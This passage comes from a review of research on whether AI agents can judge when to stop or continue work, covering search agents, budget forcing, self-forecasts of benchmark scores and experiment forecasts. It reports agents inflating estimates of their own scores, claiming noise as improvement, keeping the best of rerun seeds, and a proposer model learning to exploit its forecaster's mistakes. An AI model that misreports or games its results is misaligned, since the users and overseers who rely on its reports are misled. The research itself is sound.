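To avoid both errors, researchers copy the full history of a run at a checkpoint. They tell the model to give its final answer immediately on one copy, and the score of that answer estimates the stop-now value. They let the other copy, or the original run, continue to the end, and its score estimates the continue value. If they also want a forecast, they ask for it on a third copy so that the question cannot influence either branch. A single pair of branches gives noisy estimates, so some researchers, including Zhou and colleagues, run several continuations from each point.

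Because the researchers choose the checkpoints, the results also cover points where the agent would have made the other choice. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a study of ways to steer agents mid-task, applies this principle by measuring the effect of steering at every step of every run, not only at those where a warning signal fires.

Researchers can branch an attempt only if they can copy its environment. They can copy a conversation or a folder of files, but not the state of the world after an agent has sent an email. In some environments they don't need an answer-now branch, because the environment scores unfinished work. Zhao and colleagues used one of these, ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks. Their recorded attempts all ran to the end or to a step limit, so they knew the score at each checkpoint and what happened afterwards.

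The result also depends on what counts as continuing. For runs in which the score could fall, Zhao and colleagues took the highest score from the checkpoint onward as the result of continuing. *STARE* (2026), which trains agents that answer questions about long videos to stop earlier, similarly compares the loss from answering now, including a penalty for computation, with the lowest loss at any later point in the same recorded run, which it describes as a hindsight surrogate for the true continue value. Choosing the best later point in hindsight favors continuing, because the agent may not be able to identify that point during the run. If the answers at two later checkpoints each have an independent 50% chance of being right, at least one is right 75% of the time, but an agent that cannot tell which is right will still succeed only half the time.

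An agent can also abandon an unfinished attempt and start again. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) gives a formula for this choice in work on olympiad mathematics. Let s(k) be the chance of solving a problem within *k* blocks of reasoning. Another *h* blocks on the same attempt add s(k + h) − s(k) to the chance of success, while using them for a new attempt, if the first has not succeeded, adds (1 − s(k))·s(h). If each block has the same independent chance *p* of success, both expressions equal (1 − p)^k·[1 − (1 − p)^h], and the choice makes no difference. If s(2) is 0.10 and s(4) is 0.40, two more blocks add 0.30 when used to continue the old attempt but only 0.09 when used for a new one. If s(2) is 0.40 and s(4) is 0.45, continuing adds 0.05 and a new attempt adds 0.24.

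### An agent with a broken search tool

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, combined branching with direct questions about both values. Their agents answered questions that each required two facts from different encyclopedia articles. Each question had its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts. An agent could take up to eight actions, each of which was a search, a keyword lookup or a final answer.

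To simulate a broken tool, the researchers replaced search results with paragraphs from other questions' knowledge bases. Depending on the run, the tool never worked, recovered after one, two or three failed results, failed from the third result onward, or worked throughout. An agent that gave up at the first useless result would miss answers it could have found, and one that never gave up would waste its whole budget on a broken tool.

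The agents recognized the failures. After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, whether the result had been useful. Every model whose judgments they recorded called the failed results useless 97% to 100% of the time. The models were not simply calling every result useless, because when they first retrieved a paragraph with a supporting fact, most called it useful 77% to 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

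Most of the agents kept searching even after judging five results in a row from a dead source useless. After that point, Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B 1 of 282, Qwen2.5-7B 3 of 122 and Qwen3-32B 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 1 of 284 questions on its own, but it got 114 of them right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped more readily, but it still ran out of actions on 29 of 65 questions. In a separate run, it had judged five results in a row useless on all 65.

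For the three smallest models, Zhang and colleagues compared answering at that point with what the agent went on to do. The table pools results from four kinds of source: one that worked, one that was dead, one that recovered after two failures, and one that returned on-topic paragraphs without the needed facts. The last column gives the realised gain from continuing, with its 95% interval.

| Model | Cases | Success if it answered now | Success if it went on | Realised gain |
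|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 461 | 0.171 | 0.065 | −0.106 (−0.145 to −0.065) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 610 | 0.159 | 0.005 | −0.154 (−0.191 to −0.119) |
| Qwen3-8B | 544 | 0.149 | 0.013 | −0.136 (−0.169 to −0.104) |

Continuing used about 2.5 more tool calls and lowered success in all three models, mostly because agents ran out of actions before answering, not because more searching made their answers worse. Unanswered questions counted as wrong, but the original prompt mentioned neither this rule nor the action limit. Most of the loss would have disappeared if the software around the agent had saved a best guess before each further search and submitted it at the end.

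### What the models expected

At each decision point, Zhang and colleagues also asked three models to estimate the probability that they would eventually answer correctly if they kept consulting the knowledge base, and the probability that they would answer correctly if they gave their best answer now. The difference is the forecast gain from continuing. The table gives the approximate realised values with a dead source and the error the researchers report for each model.

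| Model | Realised continue value | Realised stop-now value | Reported error | Effect on the forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 0.19 | Overestimates continuing | Too high |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.17 | Underestimates answering now | Too high |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.14 | Overestimates answering now | Too low |

Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are each too confident about one option, but these errors have opposite effects on the forecast gain. The last column shows the effect of the reported error alone. The full error in a model's forecast gain also depends on its forecast for the other option, and Zhang and colleagues plot the forecasts without reporting an average error for the difference.

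A count of decision points supports the direction in the table for Llama-3.1-8B. Its forecasts favored answering at 595 points across the dead source and the on-topic but unhelpful one. The model used nearly eight tool calls per question on the dead source, so the 300 questions there alone gave about 2,000 decision points. Its forecasts therefore failed to favor answering at most of these points, although answering would have succeeded more often. Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts favored answering at 2,443 points, even though its runs on the dead source were only about half as long.

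An agent cannot know that a dead source will never recover, so comparing its forecasts with the actual outcome is a little unfair. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts of continuing with those of an ideal observer. The observer first treats four kinds of source as equally likely, then updates on the useless results and averages the realised success of continuing over the kinds that remain plausible. The question also introduced error because it gave the model "an unspecified number of tool interactions left". A forecast that assumed twenty more searches was therefore for a different continue value from the one the researchers measured.

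Some of the optimism about continuing may also come from the model's failure to foresee its own behavior. A model could reasonably assume that it would search a few more times and then answer from memory. In the unaided runs with the dead source, Qwen3-8B's success was only 0.007 because it didn't go on to answer. When the researchers told it about the eight-action limit and the scoring rule, its success rose to 0.203, about what it would have achieved by answering immediately.

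The models rarely answered, even when their own forecasts favored it. Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of the 595 points where its forecasts favored answering (5%), and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443 (11%). Better forecasts would have changed little for these agents unless something had also made the agents act on them.

### How budgets and rules changed stopping

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of getting the agents to stop. They told the agents that they could answer from memory, stated the budget with a running counter, or added a rule to the prompt to answer after five useless results in a row. In the enforced version of the rule, the surrounding software counted the results that the agent judged useless and, after five in a row, removed every action except answering. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the six patterns of failure and recovery.

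| Model | Unaided | Budget stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced | Budget stated and rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.192 | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.237 | 0.375 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.263 | 0.312 | 0.267 | 0.328 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.448 | 0.464 | 0.439 | 0.474 | 0.478 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.509 | 0.581 | 0.526 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.501 | – | – | 0.598 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (100 questions) | 0.632 | – | – | 0.653 | – |

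By this measure, stating the budget worked about as well as the enforced rule, but for a different reason. The three smaller models mostly waited until the deadline to answer, giving 51% to 79% of their answers to dead-source questions on the last permitted action. Doubling the budget moved the median answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth and raised Qwen3-8B's tool calls on the dead source from 5.8 to 12.0 per question, with no gain in success. Under the enforced rule, those calls rose only from 5.1 to 5.5.

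To find out what made agents stop, the researchers took the chance of answering when every result so far had been useless and subtracted the chance at the same step when only the recent results had been. An agent that stops because useless results pile up should have a positive difference. The four unaided Qwen and Llama models had differences between −0.11 and −0.02, and with the budget stated, the three smaller ones had differences between −0.20 and −0.10. The enforced rule, which guarantees a positive difference, produced +0.33 to +0.37. A negative difference can also mean that an agent answers because it found something useful earlier, but when a statistical model separated the two effects, the unaided smaller models still showed almost no response to further useless results.

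One condition came close to making the agents act on a forecast of the gain from continuing. At every step, the prompt showed the agent its running count of useless results and asked it to compare its chance of success if it continued with its chance if it answered now, then write down a decision. Qwen2.5-7B's success rose to 0.360, because it stopped early whether or not the results had been useless. Llama-3.1-8B's success hardly changed (0.266), and Qwen3-8B's fell slightly (0.426).

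The right time to stop depends on how likely the tool is to recover, and the enforced rule suited tools that recover after at most three failures. When the researchers made the tool recover after the fifth failure, just as the rule took effect, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 0.410 without the rule and 0.197 with it. When the tool never recovered, the rates were 0.007 without the rule and 0.153 with it. The agent has the same evidence after five failures in both cases, but continuing raises its success rate by 0.213 if the tool recovers and lowers it by 0.146 if it doesn't. If these were the only two possibilities, Qwen3-8B should continue only when the chance of recovery is above 0.146 ÷ (0.146 + 0.213), or about 41%.

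The evidence on behavior is firmer than the evidence on forecasts. Zhang and colleagues preregistered their predictions that the enforced rule would raise success and that stating the budget would move answers to the deadline. They defined the same-step comparison only after seeing earlier results, so they tested it again as the primary measure on 300 new questions, where all 19 of their registered tests passed. The gain for Claude Sonnet 5 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). They kept the registration document themselves rather than depositing it with an outside registry. The two-probability forecasts were a descriptive addition, and the comparison of answering with continuing after five useless results was exploratory.

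### Forcing a model to reason for longer

The branches in the search experiment began before the agent had answered. To measure the gain from effort after a model is ready to answer, an experiment has to make the model continue. *When More Thinking Hurts* does this with budget forcing. Whenever the model stops reasoning before it reaches its budget, the software adds the word "Wait" so that it continues. When the model reaches the budget, the software ends the reasoning and makes it answer. The model made no forecasts, so the experiment measures only realised gains.

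On the 60 AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The accuracy of s1-32B rose from 24.8% to 47.6%, then fell to 45.8%. Every problem has an answer at every budget, so these late declines cannot come from easy problems dropping out of the average, which Zhou and colleagues found to be the cause in some other curves. On MATH-500, accuracy peaked at around 1,500 tokens for the easiest levels and rose up to about 8,000 tokens for the hardest.

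The paper also counts how often answers changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, as the budget grew. It concludes that harmful changes outnumber helpful ones from about 7,000 tokens onward. It describes each count as covering all changes from the given budget up to 16,000 tokens.

| Budget | Accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 118 | 38 |
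| 4,000 | 46.5% | 87 | 52 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 43 | 61 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 24 | 79 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 11 | 83 |

These counts cannot be right as described. Each later starting point covers fewer changes, so neither column could rise, but the last column does. No changes can follow the final budget. The counts also conflict with the accuracies. The change in accuracy must equal the number of answers that turned right minus the number that turned wrong, divided by the number of problems. From 12,000 tokens onward, the counts imply a change of (24 − 79) / 60, a fall of 92 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

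The 0.9-point drop in accuracy after 12,000 tokens is also only weak evidence of a decline. Each of the 60 problems is worth 1.67 points, so the drop is about half a problem. The paper describes a single deterministic answer per problem and budget, which could not produce a fraction of a problem without further averaging. The experiment supports the conclusion that gains shrink as the budget grows, but not the 7,000-token threshold.

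### Predicting how an answer would change

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, studied a related kind of forecast in models that accept both text and images. They withheld one of two inputs. In one task, for example, a model had to name a film's genres from its plot summary without seeing the poster. They asked the model for its answer, for the answer it would give with the missing input, and whether the input it had was enough to settle the question. Then they supplied both inputs and compared the new answer with the forecast. They tested ten models on four tasks, withholding each input in turn, which gave 80 combinations.

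| Task | Median share of answers the model predicted would change | Median share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Whether a function is odd or even | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions from several cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% |

In 78 of the 80 combinations, more answers changed than the models had predicted, and in the other two no answers changed. The models also seldom claimed that their evidence was insufficient. When they did so on film genres, the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of cases, but they had made that claim for a median of only 13.9% of the answers that changed.

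The researchers scored agreement between answers without regard to correctness, and an answer can change from right to wrong or from one wrong answer to another. So although the result looks like a large underestimate of the benefit of more evidence, it does not show that the models underestimated a gain in score.

Asking for a specific future answer also makes a model predict fewer changes, even if it forecasts perfectly. Suppose a model knows that, once it sees the poster, it will keep its current set of genres with probability 0.4 and switch to each of six other sets with probability 0.1. Its best single guess is the current set, so if every film were like this, it would predict no changes but change its answer in 60% of cases. Asking for the probability of a change would avoid this problem.

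Javadov and colleagues checked whether their prompts had caused the gap. They had originally told the models that repeating the current answer was expected whenever the missing input would add nothing. For the two models they retested, removing that remark raised the median share of film-genre answers predicted to change from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across four alternative wordings, more answers changed than the models predicted in 52 of 64 combinations, and fewer changed in 4. Asking for forecasts also altered some of the answers, so they recalculated the film-genre result using the same prompt before and after supplying the missing input. The median share of answers that changed was then 71.0% or 60.6%, depending on the prompt, compared with a predicted 8.8%.

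### Few direct questions about the gain

It is hard to find studies that ask a model how many points another attempt would add and then make it take the attempt. The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, because the difference between the two probabilities they collected is a forecast gain, and they measured both realised values. But they asked about more searching within one attempt, used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested the forecasts in an environment where the tool often failed. Their results show errors in both directions, but cannot show which direction is more common among the much stronger agents that now write software.

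More studies predict gains without using the model's own statements. Zhao and colleagues describe their own external predictor and also Re-FORC, which uses the model's internal activations to forecast the improvement from additional reasoning tokens. Such a system may predict gains well even when the model's stated forecast is poor, so its accuracy is not evidence about the forecast a model would give if asked.

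### Does the instruction to continue cause needless changes?

An agent told to improve finished work may change something just because it was told to. If so, forcing it to continue would measure the harm done by the instruction as well as the value of the extra effort. This problem is especially likely with budget forcing, because "Wait" suggests that something is wrong. *When More Thinking Hurts* examined a sample of 80 answers that turned from right to wrong, and in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer. In one counting problem, it correctly reached 220, decided to double-check, concluded that it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198.

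The paper compares these forced runs with 312 natural runs, in which DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced to. Accuracy fell with length in both, from 54.2% to 47.3% in the natural runs and from 53.8% to 48.2% in the forced ones. The paper concludes that forcing did not cause the decline. The comparison can't establish this, because the longest natural runs are on the hardest problems, as in any ordinary log, so the two declines could have different causes.

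A better check varies the instruction and keeps the starting point fixed. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, took 192 finished submissions from two of its tasks and had a new run of the same model work on each for another hour. The new run received only the submission from the earlier attempt. A neutral instruction gave the model one more hour to improve the work. A second version added instructions to measure the current submission first, compare every change with that submission under the same conditions, and resubmit the original if no change was better.

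If the neutral wording had caused many harmful changes, and the checks could detect them, the second version should have scored higher. The difference in hidden score was −0.0007 after the researchers excluded a pair in which technical errors had disrupted one run. This is some evidence against the objection, but both versions told the model to improve the work, so the comparison does not measure the effect of that request. The checks were also limited. For one model, every starting submission on the page-layout task already had the highest score the cap allowed on the public cases, so further improvement could not raise that score.

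The objection applies less to the search experiment, where the continuing branch was the agent's own uninterrupted run and only the answer-now branch needed an instruction. But an instruction to stop can also distort scores. The models in that experiment often copied the word "answer" from the prompt's template instead of answering the question, including 2,628 times in the answer-now branch. When Zhang and colleagues asked again for a real answer in these cases, Qwen3-8B's stop-now value on the dead source rose from 0.14 to 0.19. Without this correction, the experiment would have understated the loss from continuing.

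Whether researchers should remove the effect of the instruction depends on the decision they want to inform. If a user plans to send every finished patch back with the words "improve this", the measured gain should include the effect of any needless changes, because the user will get those too. If the agent decides whether to continue, nobody will have told it that the patch needs improving, so a gain measured under that instruction could be too low.

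## Forecasts of final scores and experimental results

Many engineering and research tasks have no pass mark. An agent that has made a program faster can usually make it faster still, so it needs to know how good its work is and how much more it could gain. If the coding agent's patch were meant to speed up a program, the agent might expect it to score 0.80 on the hidden tests when it would score 0.60, or expect a rewrite to add 0.10 when it would add 0.02. It might also try the rewrite, measure a 3% speed-up and count it as progress, even though the same code's speed varies by 5% from run to run.

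The agent in these examples misjudges its current score, expects too much from the next change, and mistakes noise for improvement. Correcting one of these errors does not correct the others. For example, an agent that knows its current score exactly can still overestimate how much a rewrite will help, and an agent with modest expectations can still keep a useless change after a lucky measurement.

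### Misjudging the present score

The largest body of evidence on misjudged scores comes from *OWE-Bench*, which has 26 tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks include designing an aircraft, rebuilding machine parts from drawings and training small language models. The agent can test its work on development cases, and a grader scores the final submission on hidden cases. A score of 0 corresponds to the starting solution and 100 to an estimate of the best attainable result. Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task.

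After each attempt, the researchers gave the same model the task instructions and the log of its run. In one reply, without tools, the model had to forecast its scores on the development cases and the hidden cases, with an 80% interval for the hidden score. The researchers also pointed out the difference between the two sets and asked for the main risk, which should, if anything, have lowered the forecasts. On 21 of the tasks, they could grade both sets by the same rule and compare the results with the forecasts. Since the work was finished, these were forecasts of the stop-now value, although the model made them afterwards from the log, not at submission.

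All fourteen models forecast higher hidden scores than they achieved, by an average of 21 points (95% interval 18 to 25). The excess ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Beam's forecasts were still several times too high, because it averaged only 3.3 points across the whole benchmark. The models' 80% intervals contained the hidden score in 55% of runs and were too high in another 44%.

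A model can overrate its hidden score because it overrates its work even on the development cases, or because it expects too small a drop from the development cases to the hidden ones. If *D* and *H* are the actual development and hidden scores, and *d* and *h* are the forecasts, then

h − H = (d − D) + [(D − H) − (d − h)].

The actual drop averaged 17.6 points, but the models forecast a drop of only 5.5. This underestimate accounts for about 12 of the 21 points, and overestimated development scores account for the other 9. On the 14 tasks where the models' forecasts of their development scores were within 5 points, the forecast drop was 7 points and the actual drop was 20. The researchers chose these tasks after seeing the results, but the comparison supports the view that the models' forecasts mainly failed to account for unfamiliar cases.

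How much of the drop the models expected depended on how the development cases related to the hidden ones.

| Development cases | Tasks | Average drop in score | Share of the drop that models expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 | about a fifth |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 | 55% |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 | 27% |

Before reading any forecasts, the researchers set two conditions for supporting the claim that agents cannot tell whether their work will hold up. The forecasts had to exceed the hidden scores, and the models had to expect less than half of the drop where it was largest. The forecasts did exceed the hidden scores, which supports the claim that models overrate finished work. The models expected less than half of the drop where the cases differed by design, but slightly more than half where the development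 cases came with answers, so the test only partly supports the claim that they miss most of the drop.

The errors were especially large for recognizing faults in unfamiliar machines and filling cloud gaps in satellite images of new regions. On these tasks, the models forecast hidden scores of 75 to 82 but got 24 to 33. They forecast drops of 15 to 18 points, but the actual drops were 67 and 70.

The agents' judgments during their runs were no more accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 read every log and recorded the agent's last stated expectation of its score or, if there was none, its last measurement. Such an estimate appeared in 89% of runs and was on average 25 points above the hidden score. When agents knew their development scores, they overestimated their hidden scores by 18.5 points. This is close to the 20.4-point drop from development to hidden scores on those tasks, so the agents were treating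 the development score almost as if it were the final one. In about half of the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its work would not generalize, but the forecasts for those runs were as inflated as the rest.

The forecasts still helped somewhat in choosing among attempts. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight recovered 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought, compared with 50% for picking the one with the highest development score. A user could therefore choose the best of several attempts using the development scores alone, but would need to lower both the scores and the forecasts to estimate how good that attempt is.

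### What an inflated score implies for further effort

A model that overrates its finished work can forecast less further gain, so it may stop too early. In one set of attempts at compressing a log of database changes, Opus stopped about an hour early because it believed little was left to gain. It had tested its program mainly on patterns its rules already handled. Across all models, development scores on that task were 54 points higher than hidden scores.

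The expected gain from further effort can be smaller than the room for improvement, because an agent may be unable to make the improvements. In the continuation experiment described earlier, another hour under the neutral instruction raised the hidden score by an average of only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.020. The extra hour raised scores for designing concrete buildings by 0.018 for Opus and 0.025 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. For arranging a program's functions in memory, it raised Sol's score by 0.029 but lowered Opus's by 0.051. Continuing the original run might have produced a different gain, because the new run received the submission without the reasoning behind it.

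Opus's development score stayed flat while its hidden score fell, so Opus had no sign of the loss. This was common. Under the two instructions together, the hidden score got worse in 92 continuations, and in 80 of those the development score held steady or rose. The researchers did not ask the agents to forecast the gain from the extra hour, so the experiment does not show whether the agents would have overestimated it.

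### Predicting whether an experiment will pass

Forecasts made before a change can show whether a model expects too much of it. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) collected such forecasts for small research experiments. Six models, working alone or in teams, each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five experiments per paper. For each experiment, the agent fixed a statistic and a threshold in advance and stated the probability that the result would pass. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those the proposer had ranked last, so the selection effect described earlier cannot explain the forecast errors.

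The constant forecast in the table assigns every experiment a probability of passing equal to *p*, the actual pass rate of the model's proposals. Its Brier score is therefore *p*(1 − *p*).

| Model | Experiments that passed | Average forecast | Brier score of the forecasts | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | too high | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | too low | 0.22 | 0.25 |
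| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | too low | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | too high | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | too high | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | too high | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Five of the six models did better than the constant forecast, even though that forecast uses a pass rate nobody could have known in advance. By contrast, the coding agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues did worse than a constant forecast when they judged their own work. The models and tasks differ, but the results are a reason not to assume that models are always poor at forecasts about themselves.

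An overconfident forecast of passing does not necessarily mean that the model expected too large an effect, because the agents chose their own thresholds. Suppose a model's forecast of a difference is normally distributed, with a mean of 6 percentage points and a standard deviation of 3. It should give a 63% chance of exceeding 5 points and a 25% chance of exceeding 8. If the model is right about the mean but understates its uncertainty, it will give too high a probability of exceeding 5 points and too low a probability of exceeding 8.

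Whether an experiment passed depended partly on the threshold its agent chose. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at 5 points and passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and failed, although three language models that reviewed the results judged that all four supported the idea. Astra and Sol usually required the edge of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, which is harder than requiring the average to clear it. Of the experiments that language-model auditors judged sound, 25% of those by Astra and Sol passed, compared with 52% of those by Fable and Opus.

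Passing is also an imperfect measure of what an experiment achieved. The reviewers found informative evidence in half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds, mostly evidence against the hypothesis. They found the evidence inconclusive in 20% of those that passed. An experiment that is forecast to fail may therefore still be informative.

The agents tended to prioritize experiments that were more likely to pass. Their first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, taking the experiment that the agent wrote down first did about as well. Kanke had each agent make its proposals only once per paper, so the study does not show how much the forecasts or rankings would vary if an agent tried again.

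Most of these experiments extended a paper or checked its claims, and the agents were not trying to raise their own scores. The study therefore examines expectations about the next result, but does not measure the gain from improving a piece of work.

### Predicting the size of an improvement

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* concerns forecasts of gain, although the forecaster judges another model's ideas. One model, the proposer, suggests a change to the recipe for training a small language model, such as a different learning rate schedule. GPT-6-sol then predicts how much the change will reduce the validation loss, a measure of how badly the small model predicts text it was not trained on. The gain is *b* − *l*, where *b* is the loss with the reference recipe and *l* is the loss with the change.

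The forecaster is told to predict the median gain, so a small chance of a very large gain should not raise its forecast. Its prompt also includes records of past experiments, each with a task, a proposal and its measured gain. The researchers began with 100 records and never retrained the forecaster, so any improvement in its predictions had to come from better records.

They used the predictions to train the proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, by reinforcement learning. Running every proposal in a typical training plan would take 25,600 experiments, which they estimate at more than 1.1 million GPU-hours. But a proposer trained on predicted gains will produce more and more of the proposals whose gains the forecaster overestimates most, which is a strong form of the selection effect.

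To limit the problem, the researchers periodically ran the proposals with the highest predictions and added the real results to the forecaster's records. They compared this with training in which the forecaster kept only its original 100 records. At several stages, they ran four new proposals per test case and checked how often the forecasts ranked a pair of proposals correctly, where chance would give 50%.

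| | Original records only | Records updated during training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order, early in training (step 16) | 72% | between 61% and 69% |
| Pairs in the right order, late in training (step 128) | 37% | 61% |
| Average excess of predicted over real gain at step 96 | about 2.0 | 0.85 |

In the last row, one unit of excess is the run-to-run variation of the reference recipe or the spread of the predicted gains on that task, whichever is larger. The excess fell to 0.17 by step 128 with updated records, but the forecasts made with the original records ended up worse than guessing because the proposer had learned to exploit the forecasts' mistakes.

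A change to the optimizer, the method that adjusts a model's weights during training, shows how this happened. The forecaster predicted that the change would improve results on a family of models called NanoChat by 0.7 to 1.25 units, but it made them worse by 1.46. With the original records, the share of NanoChat proposals that used the change rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. When the forecaster received the real result, the share fell to 8%.

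Adding results for the highest-rated proposals led to a larger average real gain (17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text) than adding results for current proposals chosen at random (10.8). Forecast errors do harm only when they change a decision, so corrections are most useful for proposals that the agent is about to favor.

Past results and training also changed the quality of the proposals. The next table gives results for small models that generate text from left to right. A positive gain means the proposal improved the small model.

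| Proposer | Average gain (thousandths of a bit per byte) | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 past results | +4.0 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6-sol | +6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 past results | +6.2 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained on predicted gains | +17.1 | 39.2% |

With past results, GPT-6-sol made fewer harmful proposals, but its average gain did not rise. Training raised Qwen's average gain much more, but 12 of the 60 test cases, all from the Qwen3 family of small models, account for 79% of the trained proposer's total gain. On NanoChat, its proposals were still slightly harmful on average.

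Some of the individual gains are also hard to distinguish from noise. On one task in the OLMo-3 family, repeated runs of the unchanged recipe had a standard deviation of 5.6 thousandths, while the trained proposer's average gain across that family was 7.4 thousandths. An agent often has only one result when it decides what to try next.

### Taking noise for a gain

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, examined what agents conclude from such results. They used a language model to find the agents' verdicts in the logs of existing runs, and software to check that each quoted verdict was in the log. For two benchmarks, they could compare the verdicts with the recorded results. They compared 310 experiments from the nanoGPT speedrun, where agents try to train a small language model faster than the current record, and 150 from Chip-Bench, where agents try to improve a hardware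 design. An improvement counted as real if it beat the best result so far in the same run.

| Agent's verdict | Speedrun: real improvement | Speedrun: later experiment built on it | Chip-Bench: real improvement | Chip-Bench: later experiment built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 91% | 29% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No verdict stated | 3% | 33% | 31% | 51% |

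On the speedrun, the verdicts were informative but far too optimistic. The agents almost always built on a claimed improvement, and 194 of their 324 follow-up experiments (60%) extended one that was not real. On Chip-Bench, a claimed improvement was no more likely to be real than a result the agent had not commented on, and the agents built on claimed improvements no more often than on other results.

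Rerunning one speedrun configuration changed the loss by more than most changes to the configuration did, so noise probably caused many of the false claims. But the comparison checks each result against the run's best without testing for noise, so it counts a repeatable improvement over the starting point as false if it falls short of that best, and a lucky result as real if it sets a new one.

A simple calculation shows how little a new best may mean. Suppose an agent runs 50 experiments in which no change has any effect, so the results differ only by chance. The *n*th result beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/n, and the expected number of new bests after the first experiment is

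1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50 ≈ 3.5.

If the agent compares every result only with the first one, it will see an improvement in an average of 24.5 of the remaining 49 experiments. About 14% of its claimed improvements would then count as real, even though none of the changes had any effect. The agents on the speedrun may still have made progress, but the 16% found there does not show that 16% of their claimed improvements would appear again in a rerun.

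An agent can reduce this error by repeating both the old and the new configuration several times before comparing them. Repeating only the new one and keeping its best result makes the error worse. Shi and colleagues found instances of GPT models doing this on a third benchmark, where the agents reran a recipe with different random seeds and kept the highest score.

An agent that judges the next try by how often recent ones succeeded can overestimate its value, even when those successes were real improvements. On Chip-Bench, an agent's fourth and later tries of the same idea beat the run's best result so far about as often as its first three did (33% against 28%), but the improvements were getting smaller. These later tries made up 36% of the experiments and brought only 10% of the total gain.

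New ideas were more productive, and many agents left much of their time unused. The median Chip-Bench run stopped after 19% of its time budget, and on every task the best run stopped later than the worst. This only suggests that working longer helps, because an agent may also have more reason to continue when its run is going well.

### Planning repetitions and long jobs

Repeating experiments reduces noise but takes more computing time, so an agent has to decide how many repetitions it needs and estimate how long they will take. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) tested such plans on simulated GPUs, which replay recorded training jobs with their original durations and results. Three Claude models wrote the plans, including a guess at how long each job would take, and a program carried them out.

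In one task, agents had to determine with 95% confidence which of three optimizers gave the lowest average loss, or report that the evidence could not separate them. They could use up to 49 training runs. The researchers' own schedule, which checked the evidence at points fixed in advance, needed 24. Of the 48 plans, 27 included intermediate checks, and these took between 0.64 and 1.30 times as long as the researchers' schedule. Seventeen of the others used all 49 training runs, and those with a valid finishing time took slightly more than twice as long as the schedule. Unlike the speedrun agents, which had drawn conclusions from too little evidence, these agents collected more than they needed.

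A second task required the results of 38 evaluations on eight GPUs. One evaluation took 8.1 hours, so all 38 could finish in about that time only if that one started immediately. Starting it two hours late would make the full set take at least 10.1 hours, 1.25 times as long as the best schedule.

Every plan underestimated this job's length relative to its estimates for the others, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. In 45 of 47 runs, the program started the job only after a first wave of others, and 28 runs took at least 1.25 times as long as the best schedule. The agents' guesses were only part of the cause. When Pakhomov and colleagues put the true length into the plans and recalculated the schedules, the program started the job at once in only 21 of the 47 cases. In another 21, it instead used its own prediction, based on the lengths of similar jobs, which were much shorter.

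These guesses are about how long a job would take, so they don't show whether the agents expected too high a score. They also concern a single unusually long job, and the factor of 1.4 to 12 is not an estimate of how far agents misjudge ordinary jobs. But one such mistake can determine when the whole project finishes, even if the agents' estimates are accurate on average.

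## Comparisons with an outside forecaster

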